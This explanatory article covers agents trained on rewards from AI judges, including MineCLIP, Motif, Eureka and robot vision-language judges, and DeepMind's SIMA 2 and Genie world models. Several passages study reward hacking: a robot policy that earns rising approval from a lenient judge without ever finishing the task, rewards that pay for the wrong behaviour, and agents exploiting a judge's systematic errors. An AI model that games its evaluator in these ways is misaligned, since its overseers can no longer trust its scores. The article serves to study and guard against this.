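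On eight tasks that a program could check, agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well overall as agents trained with hand-written rewards, though the results varied widely. The MineCLIP agents hunted cows successfully in 83.5% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the hand-written reward, but sheared sheep in 12.1%, compared with 52.3%. The MineCLIP agents also received a bonus when the program confirmed success, so these results don't come from MineCLIP alone.

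### Yes or no

Voyager's critic (2023) returns true or false and can judge only from a written description of the player's state. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider.

Robotics researchers now use vision-language models in the same role. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) looks at 16 frames from a robot's attempt. Its yes-or-no answers accepted too many failed attempts, so *VLAW* instead accepts an attempt only if the model gives the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled recordings, this change greatly reduced the number of failures accepted. A stricter cut-off will usually reject more real successes too.

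### Preferences

A language model can also compare two events and choose the better one. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried this in NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages when, for example, the player kills a monster or bumps into a wall. They prompted Llama 2 to choose the better of two messages, or neither. Then they trained a small network to give each message a number r that fits these choices. According to this network, the probability that message a is better than message b is

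P(a better than b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Suppose killing a monster has an r of 2 and bumping into a wall has an r of 0. The predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers killing the monster is then 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 88%. If Llama 2 does prefer it, training widens the gap between the two numbers, and if it chooses neither, training narrows the gap. After training, the numbers serve as rewards. The researchers ignore low rewards and reduce the reward for a message each time it reappears, so that an agent can't get much reward by repeating one event.

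An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried deeper into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agent trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters and stayed alive longer. Because a player who dies can't earn any more reward, the agent could have learned to stay alive even if Llama 2 didn't prefer survival.

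Training on both rewards together raised the score further. But Klissarov and colleagues found that adding a task's own reward to sensible preferences could produce an agent that no longer did the task as intended. They call this misalignment by composition.

Other researchers apply the method to images and recordings. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward network. This avoids errors in a learned reward, which would carry over into everything trained on it, but the preferences can still be wrong.

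### Rewards written as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as a Python function. GPT-4 receives a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 functions, and a program trains a policy with each one and keeps the function whose policy does best. GPT-4 then reads a report on how each part of that reward changed during training and writes 16 more. Five separate searches of five rounds each give GPT-4 up to 400 attempts per task.

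In a published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. GPT-4's first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised version is

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

Here, the rotation term grows as the object approaches its target position, and the closeness term grows as a fingertip approaches the object. The penalty applies when the object spins too fast, but a reader of the code can see that it is largest just above the speed limit and almost disappears at high speeds. Eureka selects functions by the policies they produce, so a function can be selected even if part of it makes little sense.

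In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote rewards that did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Eureka's search for rewards depends on a measure of success supplied with each task. For 20 of the tasks, this was a program that returned success or failure. Eureka therefore turns an existing check into a reward that is easier to learn from. It couldn't do this for building a shelter in Minecraft unless someone first supplied a check.

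### SIMA 2's rubric

SIMA 2 (2025) uses Gemini as a judge that can grade any task a person can put into words. Gemini scores a recording of an attempt from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The criteria include whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The SIMA Team then trains the agent on its own scored attempts.

The researchers wrote the rubric by using a small set of examples to adjust Gemini's prompt until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. Such pairs can show whether Gemini ranks recordings correctly, but not whether 50 is the right score to divide success from failure. The SIMA Team give no accuracy figure alongside this description.

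Some evidence suggests that graded scores work better as rewards than yes-or-no judgments. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to judge simulated robot tasks. Models trained to score progress, whether on a continuous scale or with only five levels, produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the simulator's true rewards. Models trained to answer yes or no produced much worse policies.

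### How often judges are wrong

Even a judge that is usually right can approve many failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts at a task, and the judge approves 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It then approves 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of the approved attempts are failures even though 90% of its verdicts are correct.

The same judge does better or worse depending on how good the agent is:

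| Attempts that succeed | Successes approved | Failures approved | Failures among approved recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

A judge's approval is therefore least reliable for tasks the agent can barely do, which are the ones it most needs to practise.

The clearest recent measurements of judges come from robotics. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, using progress scores that people had verified. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. No model did well across all the tasks. Two fairly small models that the team had trained for judging came first and fourth. A real robot trained with rewards from one of them learned better than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER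 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from people. These results are from January 2026, and newer models may judge better.

A judge's accuracy affects how well a policy learns. In the simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The researchers tested two judges on about 10,000 recordings from each of four groups of tasks. Both judges did poorly on one group, and the researchers attribute the policy's unusually small improvement there to this.

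### Learning to satisfy the judge

If a judge's mistakes were spread randomly over all failures, a policy could still learn from the judge's rewards. In the example above, the judge approves 90% of successes and only 10% of failures, so succeeding still earns more reward on average. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because a judge that always approves one kind of failure makes that failure as rewarding as success, and the failure is often easier to achieve.

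*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut. The judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, often approved the attempt too early, sometimes when the robot had only picked up the nut. During training, the policy received more and more approval but never completed the task. Training made the approved behaviour more common, which doesn't require the policy to contain any information about the judge.

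The researchers then had a second vision-language model rewrite the judge's instructions using three successful demonstrations, which they cut off at every possible point to get examples of unfinished work. In a task that involved moving a can, the judge had originally approved every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the best new instructions, it approved none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8% of the finished ones.

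Gumbsch and colleagues accepted this loss deliberately. When choosing instructions, they gave catching successes only a hundredth of the weight of rejecting failures, because approving a failure teaches the policy the wrong thing, while missing a success only loses it a chance to learn. Under this weighting, a judge that rejects everything gets a nearly perfect score but teaches the policy nothing, so they repeated the search ten times for each task to avoid ending up with such a judge.

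The judge's perfect record on unfinished clips came from the same clips used to choose its instructions, so the judge would probably make some mistakes on new recordings. But policies trained with the new instructions also did better at the actual tasks. A real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written check.

One of the new sets of instructions describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge recognises it more reliably that way. Someone who read the prompt to find out what the robot had learned to do would therefore misunderstand the task.

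### Training and testing with the same judge

Fan and colleagues had no program to check tasks such as digging a hole, so they used MineCLIP both to train the agents and to measure their success. The agents' success rate for digging a hole was 91.6%. Agents that had learned to exploit a mistake in MineCLIP would also have scored highly, because the test would have contained the same mistake.

The researchers compared MineCLIP's judgments with people's, using 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for each of four tasks. They measured agreement using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the recordings MineCLIP approves are real successes and it approves most of the real successes. MineCLIP scored between 97 and 100 out of 100. On YouTube clips of more complicated tasks, it scored 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house.

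A judge can agree with people on one set of recordings and still fail later in training, because training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever the judge approves. A mistake that was too rare to show up in the original recordings can then become common.

SIMA 2's practice in ASKA, a Viking survival game, has the same weakness. The same Gemini judge scored the attempts the agent trained on, its later improvement, and the human players the SIMA Team compared it with. Since the rubric covers unnecessary actions, an agent could beat an experienced player's score by taking a more direct route to the same result. The team's other test in ASKA is more convincing because anyone watching could confirm the result. After the agent had practiced, people told it to advance through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour.

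Robot simulators make it easier to check a judge because they record the position of every object. Gumbsch and colleagues could see from the simulator's data that their robot had never assembled the nut, even though its policy was getting high scores from the judge. In a commercial game without such data, the rising scores would have looked like progress unless researchers watched a sample of the later recordings. Using a different model as the final judge would also help, but only if the two models made different mistakes.

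### What training puts into the controller

Voyager relies on GPT-4's judgments of success while it plays, and it found 73% fewer items without them, but these judgments don't change any network's weights. MineCLIP's scores are used in training to update the controller's weights, and the trained controller then plays without any reward.

In this way, a model's standard of success can shape a controller that has no access to the model's verdicts. But the controller doesn't receive the standard itself, such as a definition of a shelter or a copy of the rubric. An agent rewarded for finding portals, for example, can learn to keep a portal in view instead. The goal in a judge's prompt is therefore only weak evidence of what a trained controller will pursue.

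Training a policy on a language model's judgements also makes the goal harder to change. Klissarov and colleagues produced agents with different styles of play by changing the prompt that Llama 2 received when it compared messages. Editing that prompt after training has no effect on the policy, so a developer who wants different behaviour has to retrain it. In Voyager, by contrast, changing the critic's prompt affects its next verdict.

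These systems make it hard to tell what comes from training and what comes from a prompted language model. When SIMA 2 practises, one version of Gemini produces the scores used to train another, following a rubric that researchers adjusted to fit human preferences. Removing the scoring model after training would not reduce the agent's performance, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had contributed nothing to the agent's abilities.

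## What did training add to Gemini in SIMA 2?

SIMA 2 uses one network for both planning and movement, so researchers can't replace its planner and test the rest, as they could with JARVIS-1. But they can compare the network with the Gemini model it started from. The SIMA Team did this in their December 2025 paper and found a very large difference. How to interpret that difference depends on what the training contained.

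### SIMA 1, which had no language model

SIMA 1, from March 2024, shows what gameplay training could do without Gemini. The agent, described in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024), combined two existing networks, one for matching images with text and one for predicting video, with new networks trained from scratch. It learned by imitating human players and learned language from the labels on their recordings, which limited its vocabulary to those labels.

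Such an agent can seem better at following instructions than it is, because it can guess some tasks from the screen. A knife, a cutting board and a carrot, for example, suggest what to do. The researchers therefore tried to test several instructions from the same starting point. In some tests, they interrupted one instruction with another to see whether the agent switched. In the space game No Man's Sky, the version they trained without language still succeeded in 11% of tasks, compared with 34% for SIMA 1 and 60% for experienced human players. The human score was low partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first, such as opening the starship menu before recharging a mining tool.

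SIMA 1 could use some of its skills in new games. Google DeepMind reports that agents trained on all the games but one did roughly 90% as well in the remaining game as agents trained only on that game. The skills that carried over were common to many games, such as walking down a hill or using the left mouse button to grab things. Agents trained on a single game were still better at the skills specific to it.

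### From screen images to key presses

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough to play in real time. The scaffold regularly adds the latest 720p image of the screen to a record of recent images, instructions, and the model's reasoning and replies. At each step, the model writes text that can include private reasoning, a message to the user, a series of actions, or any combination of these. A parser converts the actions into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys. Unlike Voyager, SIMA 2 gets no hidden data from the game, such as the positions of objects.

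In one example from No Man's Sky, a user asked the agent to look at some egg-shaped objects and say what they were made of. It walked to one, read the text that appeared, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. SIMA 1 could not have answered because it could only output actions.

### Recordings, written reasoning and rewards

Most of the training data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. Some played alone and afterwards described what they had done. Others played in pairs, one giving instructions and the other following them. The SIMA Team point out that only the paired recordings show actions that an instruction caused, since a description written afterwards may not match what the player intended. They cut most of the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each. Training on such pieces gives a network far more practice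 at carrying out a step than at deciding which step should come next.

The recordings also don't include what the players were thinking, so the researchers picked a fairly small number of good recordings and used Gemini Pro to add reasoning and dialogue that fitted what the player saw and did. These examples include correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row, and working towards a distant goal. The researchers call them bridge data because they connect high-level language with movement. So any lessons about planning in these examples came partly from another language model, which wrote reasons for actions a person had already taken.

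SIMA 2 writes out its reasoning before it acts, which may help. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that the target was the red house down the street and went there. The SIMA Team report only examples, but researchers could test whether the written reasoning made the difference by giving the same instruction with the reasoning switched off.

Reinforcement learning followed this supervised training. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction, and a program that could check the result. People suggested many of the tasks after exploring a random saved game. The researchers found more by running the checking programs on the recordings of human play to see where a player had achieved something. They removed tasks that people could not finish in time. The agent earned a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the scene,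 and some tasks had extra rewards for following instructions closely.

VPT's reward for diamond pickaxes was the same in every episode, whereas SIMA 2's reward depended on the instruction. The same action could therefore earn SIMA 2 a reward in one episode and nothing in the next. This kind of training favours a network that follows the current instruction over one that always pursues a particular result.

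### Gemini with and without gameplay training

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 more strictly than SIMA 1. In many tasks, the on-screen sign of success had to stay visible for several seconds, and in some the agent failed if it took too many actions after finishing. Other tasks chained several instructions together, and the agent had to complete every one. Stopping at the right time is normally good evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, but it is weaker evidence for SIMA 2 because the bridge data included examples of standing still after a task, which directly trained the agent when to stop.

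On these tests, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1. Particle News, a news aggregator, says DeepMind gave the rates as about 65% and 31%. SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced human players, but the humans had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. The humans lost time to inattention, network delays and fiddly controls, and did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was nearly as good as they were at handling objects but much worse at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in the game Valheim, for instance, usually requires a player to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly.

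The doubling can't be credited to Gemini alone, because SIMA 2 also had new training data and reinforcement learning. A cleaner comparison is with Gemini models that had no gameplay training. In the ten training environments, Flash-Lite without this training succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the researchers had put considerable effort into prompts that would get both models to write actions in the right format. If the 65% figure is roughly right, training made Flash-Lite about twenty times as successful, while using a much stronger model without the training made little difference.

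The SIMA Team conclude that large-scale pretraining on language and images does not produce competent action in these worlds, and that developers have to train it explicitly. The evidence supports this well for the Gemini models of 2025 using a keyboard and mouse. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, is quoted in the university's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, and he described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

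The result does not show that SIMA 2 learned to plan from gameplay, because a task succeeds only if the agent both chooses a suitable step and carries it out. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, two untrained models have the same overall success rate but fail for different reasons.

| Model | Chooses a suitable step | Carries it out | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, poor control only | 80% | 5% | 4% |
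| Untrained, poor planning and control | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Trained | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Training taught Gemini to use the controls and left its planning unchanged if Gemini was like the first model, but improved both if it was like the second. The SIMA Team's success rates are consistent with both possibilities. Many of the team's tasks, such as opening an inventory, need hardly any planning, so an untrained model that failed them probably had trouble with perception, timing or the controls.

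Gemini 4 Argon did much better when it didn't have to handle the controls. Faldor and colleagues tested agents that used Mineflayer to move, and these had stone tools after six minutes and iron tools after fourteen. The model is newer and stronger than the ones in the SIMA 2 tests, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it does show that a model can plan well in a game without SIMA 2's kind of training.

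### Instructions that the gameplay data did not contain

Some of SIMA 2's abilities are very unlikely to have come from its gameplay data. All of that data was in English, yet the agent can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. If a user sends an axe emoji and a tree emoji, it will chop down a tree. It can also respond to drawings. In one demonstration, the user sketched a tree on the screen and told the agent to find an object of that kind and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down.

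Gemini could already interpret a French sentence or a rough sketch before the gameplay training. Training seems to have connected that interpretation to the key presses. If a French instruction and its English equivalent produce similar activity inside the network, actions learned for one would be available for the other. This explanation is plausible, but the SIMA Team did not look inside the network to check it.

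These examples are relevant to whether an agent can take on new goals without retraining. SIMA 1 learned its instructions and actions from the same recordings and tended to fail when instructions were reworded. SIMA 2 accepts a much wider range of goals, most likely because of Gemini's pretraining. However, the SIMA Team give no success rates for foreign languages, emojis or sketches, so it isn't clear how reliable these abilities are.

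### Tests in unfamiliar games

The researchers kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of the gameplay training to measure how well SIMA 2 performs in new games. ASKA first became available in June 2024. In Minecraft, they tested SIMA 2 on 50 types of task from MineDojo, with 15 starting positions for each.

SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 task types, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 had some success with 26, including mining coal and fighting zombies. A task type may count towards the 26 even if SIMA 2 succeeded from only a few of the starting positions.

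SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, but Gemini had certainly been trained on a lot of text about it. The SIMA Team chose the game partly to see how far the agent could rely on what Gemini already knew. ASKA is a better test of an unfamiliar game because it is recent and much less has been written about it. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. When told to find a campfire, SIMA 2 wrote that it would look around first, noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, went to check, and reported that it had found one. It also picked the right buttons in menus it had never used by reading their labels.

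For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. They counted only first attempts because a person can learn a game's basic mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. Given written instructions about the controls and main rules, people succeeded in about 19% of attempts on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggest that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to these games.

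They also warn against reading too much into direct comparisons between people and the agents. People more often ran out of time, while the agents more often failed because they explored badly, so a longer time limit would probably help people more. How quickly people learn matters even more, because they play worst on their first attempt. SIMA 2's weights don't change between attempts unless someone trains it again, and it can keep only a short record of what has happened.

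The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the left mouse button. This is evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar control from the screen, but much weaker evidence that it could have planned its own way through the story, because a person gave it instructions along the way. SIMA 2 could also find its way to places that users named in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, though it had trained only in games and research environments.

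### What the training cost

According to the SIMA Team, other researchers have found that training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to hold a conversation. The team therefore mixed ordinary Gemini training data, with no gameplay in it, into the fine-tuning data, and found this crucial for preserving the model's original abilities.

The researchers then tested how much of Gemini's original ability SIMA 2 had kept after training. The table shows the change in SIMA 2's scores as a percentage of the original Gemini model's scores.

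| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These changes are relative to the original model's scores. If it had scored 60 out of 100 in mathematics, SIMA 2 would have scored about 45 after supervised training and 51 after reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team describe the losses as minor. That is fair for coding, but it understates the fall of 15% to 25% in mathematics and nearly 20% in science. Still, SIMA 2 can solve most of the problems that the original model could, and a model that had lost most of its reasoning would have done far worse.

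The SIMA Team also say that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but the loss in coding doubled, while mathematics scores partly recovered. An AIME exam has only 15 questions, so some of the change in mathematics may be due to chance.

Nothing here suggests that playing games made the model better at reasoning in general. It may have become better at planning within games, but none of these tests measures that. A test could give both models screenshots and ask them only to name the next sensible step. If the untrained model named equally good steps, something other than planning would have to explain its low success rate in the games.

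### Gemini Pro as a planner for SIMA 2

Because a game agent has to respond quickly, the researchers built SIMA 2 from a weaker model than they might otherwise have chosen. They also tried adding a stronger model, Gemini Pro. Every k steps, Gemini Pro processes the recent video and sends SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language. It also writes a summary, which the scaffold includes in Gemini Pro's next prompt. The summary can preserve information long after the images have dropped out of SIMA 2's limited record.

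This is the same division of labour as in JARVIS-1, but SIMA 2 is a far more capable controller than STEVE-1. It can interpret complicated instructions and do some reasoning of its own, so the planner can leave more of the detail to it.

In one demonstration, the user gave the pair a diagram showing how to build a campfire. The pair worked out the steps, gathered wood and stone, found the campfire in the building menu and placed it. In another, the user told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. It then went left when told to go right, and chose the item with the largest key number when told to equip the one with the smallest. The agent also played a guessing game in which it explored the world and asked questions until it identified the object the user had in mind.

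SIMA 2 alone can follow instructions, but its behaviour usually depends on the current task, not on something the user said earlier. The rule about doing the opposite had to persist through many new instructions, so it was most likely stored in the summary that Gemini Pro wrote for itself. If so, a person could read the agent's longest-lasting goal there and change it without retraining either network.

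The SIMA Team support this arrangement only with demonstrations. They don't compare success rates with and without Gemini Pro, so readers can't tell how much the stronger planner helps, how often its instructions are wrong, or whether SIMA 2 could have completed some of these tasks alone. The demonstrations do show that a model can direct play usefully even if it can barely play by itself. Gemini Pro succeeded in only 7.0% of tasks when it had to produce the key presses.

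### Remaining limits

The SIMA Team say that SIMA 2 still has difficulty with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been met. Its memory is short, partly because a longer record would slow it down, and it struggles with precise movements and complicated 3D scenes. The limits on planning and memory help explain why the team experimented with Gemini Pro.

Few outsiders can check these results because the SIMA Team released SIMA 2 as a research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. Google DeepMind still featured it as its SIMA agent on its home page in November 2026. Other groups have since made progress on the movement problem. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an openly released agent that plays full-length commercial games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the agent's main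 limitation. Its recurring failures come more from problems with memory and difficulty learning within a session.

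## What does SIMA 2 learn from machine-set tasks in games and Genie worlds?

To improve SIMA 2 in an unfamiliar game, the SIMA Team had the agent practise instead of paying people to record more demonstrations. The team used Gemini models to set the tasks and score the results.

### How the practice loop works

The researchers connect one Gemini model, the task setter, to the running game and prompt it to propose an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from the current scene. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model, the judge, scores a recording of the attempt out of 100. The researchers then train SIMA 2 on the scored recordings and repeat the process with the new version.

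Suppose the task setter proposes gathering berries from a nearby bush. In three attempts with invented scores, the agent gets 90 for walking to the bush and picking the berries, 60 for circling a hut first, and 5 for opening the map and never reaching the bush. After training on many such recordings, the agent should go to berry bushes more directly.

The task setter determines what the agent practises, and the judge determines which attempts count as good, and therefore what "gather the berries" means in practice during training. SIMA 2 determines only how to attempt each task. All the recordings it learns from come from its own play, so it must sometimes come close to succeeding to produce good examples. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite would probably have produced few recordings worth imitating.

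The researchers control the mix of tasks through the task setter's prompt. They can add the agent's latest test scores to the prompt so that the task setter proposes more tasks of the kinds the agent does badly. According to the SIMA Team, the task setter can also follow the agent's performance within a session and pick tasks on which the agent is likely to make progress. The agent learns little from tasks it always completes and gets no examples of success from tasks it never completes.

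SIMA 2 does not invent its tasks or decide whether it has learned them, although the SIMA Team write that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". Their term for this process, "self-improvement", fits the whole system of models, prompts and training better than it fits the agent.

### Practice in ASKA

The researchers first tried the loop in ASKA, a game they had kept out of SIMA 2's main training. To test whether scored practice works by itself, they replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks, walking to a rain collector, opening a workshop hut's menu and putting out a campfire. At first, the agent reached the success score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for hours. The agent's average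 came from the same judge that had scored its practice.

Scoring above 50 on every task does not necessarily mean that every attempt succeeded. The researchers tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn new tasks without human demonstrations of them, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent improved at anything else. After this practice, ASKA was no longer a held-out environment for the agent.

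For the full loop, the researchers used the task setter again and prompted it to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu is very different from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The task setter focused its tasks on this weakness, and the agent eventually learned to use the menu.

People then tested the agent by instructing it to work through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which simple items and buildings lead to more advanced ones. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. How much of the planning it did depends on how detailed the instructions were. If a person tells it to gather wood and then to open the building menu, the agent is using its skills to carry out the person's plan. A stricter test of planning would be to tell the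 agent only to build a shelter, with no further instructions during the hour.

### How Genie models generate a world

An agent that practises in ASKA mostly learns about ASKA, and developers have to license or build each additional game. Google DeepMind's Genie models could remove this limit by generating new worlds to practise in. The first Genie made two-dimensional worlds. Its successor, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), turns a single image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse.

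The image serves as the first frame. An encoder, a network that compresses pictures, turns it into a smaller grid of numbers, z_1. The player presses a key, and another network predicts the next grid from the player's action a and all the grids so far:

z_{t+1} ~ P(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t, a_t)

A decoder turns the predicted grid back into a picture, the player responds to it, and the cycle repeats. When SIMA 2 is the player, it chooses an action based on the picture, and a second network uses that action to produce the next picture.

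Genie 2's predicting network learned from a large collection of videos. In an ordinary game, a programmer specifies what each key does. Genie 2 has no such rules, so if the picture shows a robot in a forest, the network has to infer that the arrow keys move the robot and not the trees. Parker-Holder and colleagues strengthen the effect of each key press with the same kind of correction that makes STEVE-1 follow its goal more closely. Even so, one of their clips shows a ghost appearing in a garden although the player has done nothing.

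Mistakes accumulate because every frame depends on earlier ones. Suppose each frame had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a visible mistake. At 24 frames per second, the chance of at least one mistake would be 21% after ten seconds (1 − 0.999^240) and 76% after a minute (1 − 0.999^1440). Genie 2's worlds lasted up to a minute, and most published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a version of Genie that generates a world from a written description and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but its visual memory goes back only about one minute, so an agent that leaves a house for longer than that may return to a different one. Users can also type in events while the world is running, such as a change in the weather or a new character.

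SIMA 2 can do much less in Genie 3 worlds than in a game, mainly because it can take only a narrow range of actions there. Legible text is also rare unless the user includes it in the description. In ordinary games, SIMA 2 relies on written menus and hints, and most of the SIMA Team's automatic checks in commercial games read text on the screen. A Genie 3 world therefore suits finding a red mushroom much better than crafting a stone axe, and researchers need a judge to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

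### Practice in Genie 3 worlds

SIMA 2's main training used only commercial games and research environments, although Google DeepMind often presents it together with Genie 3, which can give the impression that it learned to play in generated worlds. The SIMA Team trained it in Genie 3 worlds afterwards and calls that training a preliminary example.

Earlier demonstrations had placed SIMA agents in generated worlds without training them there. In a Genie 2 world with two houses, Parker-Holder and colleagues told an agent to open either the red door or the blue one. They also tested Genie, rather than the agent, by sending the agent behind a house to see whether the generated scene stayed consistent.

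In the new experiment, the SIMA Team used Genie 3 to create urban scenes for practice and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The agent practised in the urban scenes, and the researchers trained it on scored recordings of its attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher than the original SIMA 2 on most tasks in the natural scenes, where it had not practised.

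This is better evidence of general learning than the fixed list in ASKA, because a candy store and a forest look very different. The agent may have become better at searching, by looking around, moving towards a likely object and stopping when it arrives. But it may also have got used to how Genie 3 responds to key presses, or learned to take the direct routes that the judge's rubric rewards. Any of these would raise its scores in the natural scenes, since Genie 3 generated those scenes and Gemini marked the attempts.

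Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 a harder test by measuring how far it got in the actual game, where habits that worked only in the simulation would not have helped. An equivalent test for SIMA 2 would be to have it practise in Genie worlds and then count how often it finds things in a commercial game. Comparing it with a second copy that had practised the same amount in ordinary games would show whether the generated worlds added anything.

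An agent could also learn the wrong things from errors in the simulation. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) mentions inaccurate physics and people who appear to walk backwards. It reports that the project's lead researchers don't think an agent that succeeds in such a world will necessarily work in the real one, though failure there can reveal that it is unreliable.

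In discussing generated worlds, the SIMA Team cites a 2019 proposal by team member Jeff Clune that an agent could keep learning indefinitely if it had access to every possible type of environment. He suggested that a sufficiently general world model could provide those environments. A task setter would then propose goals in each new world. The Genie 3 experiment tried a small part of this idea, using scenes and tasks that the researchers had divided into practice and test sets.

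### Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, the next version of Genie, on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, more realistic physics and human movement, and Gemini models that help steer the world.

Reports of how long Genie 4's worlds last are hard to reconcile. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already described Genie 3's worlds as consistent for several minutes, so the doubling may refer to Genie 3's one-minute visual memory. Google DeepMind's web page for the model, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that details can drift as a simulation gets longer. By any of these figures, a session would be far shorter than the hour of play that led to a shelter in ASKA.

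Gemini's role in Genie 4 resembles that of the planner in JARVIS-1. Gangwar explains that when a user describes a complicated event, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks it into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unexpected. Gemini sends its steps to the network that generates the world, whereas JARVIS-1's planner sends them to a controller that acts within the world.

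Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3 receives no information about the agent's goal and simulates only the results of the agent's actions. In a robotics experiment with Genie 4, by contrast, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A recording of the robot completing the task may show only that Genie 4 can draw what a caption describes. If an agent trained in such a world, researchers would have to keep its goal out of the captions. Otherwise, Genie 4 might show the task succeeding regardless of the agent's actions, and training would reward whatever the agent happened to do.

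Google DeepMind lists creating worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application of Genie 4, but doesn't report any such training. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* on 18 November that eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the model. Google DeepMind also offers it through the Gemini API.

### Whose goals does the agent learn?

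In ASKA, people chose the broad aim of advancing through the game and wrote it into the task setter's prompt, and Gemini turned it into specific tasks. Like the part of Voyager that writes code, SIMA 2 received only the tasks. But practice changes SIMA 2's weights, so the aim could in principle have passed from the prompt into the agent.

The results give clear evidence only that SIMA 2 learned skills. After practice, it could use the crafting menu, but people still told it what to do. The training also did little to encourage a goal of advancing through the game, since an agent that always tried to advance would have scored badly when told to go to sleep or look at a menu.

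The agent may still develop preferences from practice. If it has spent much of its training on crafting, it might default to crafting when an instruction is vague. It may also take direct routes when nobody has asked it to hurry, because the rubric penalised unnecessary actions.

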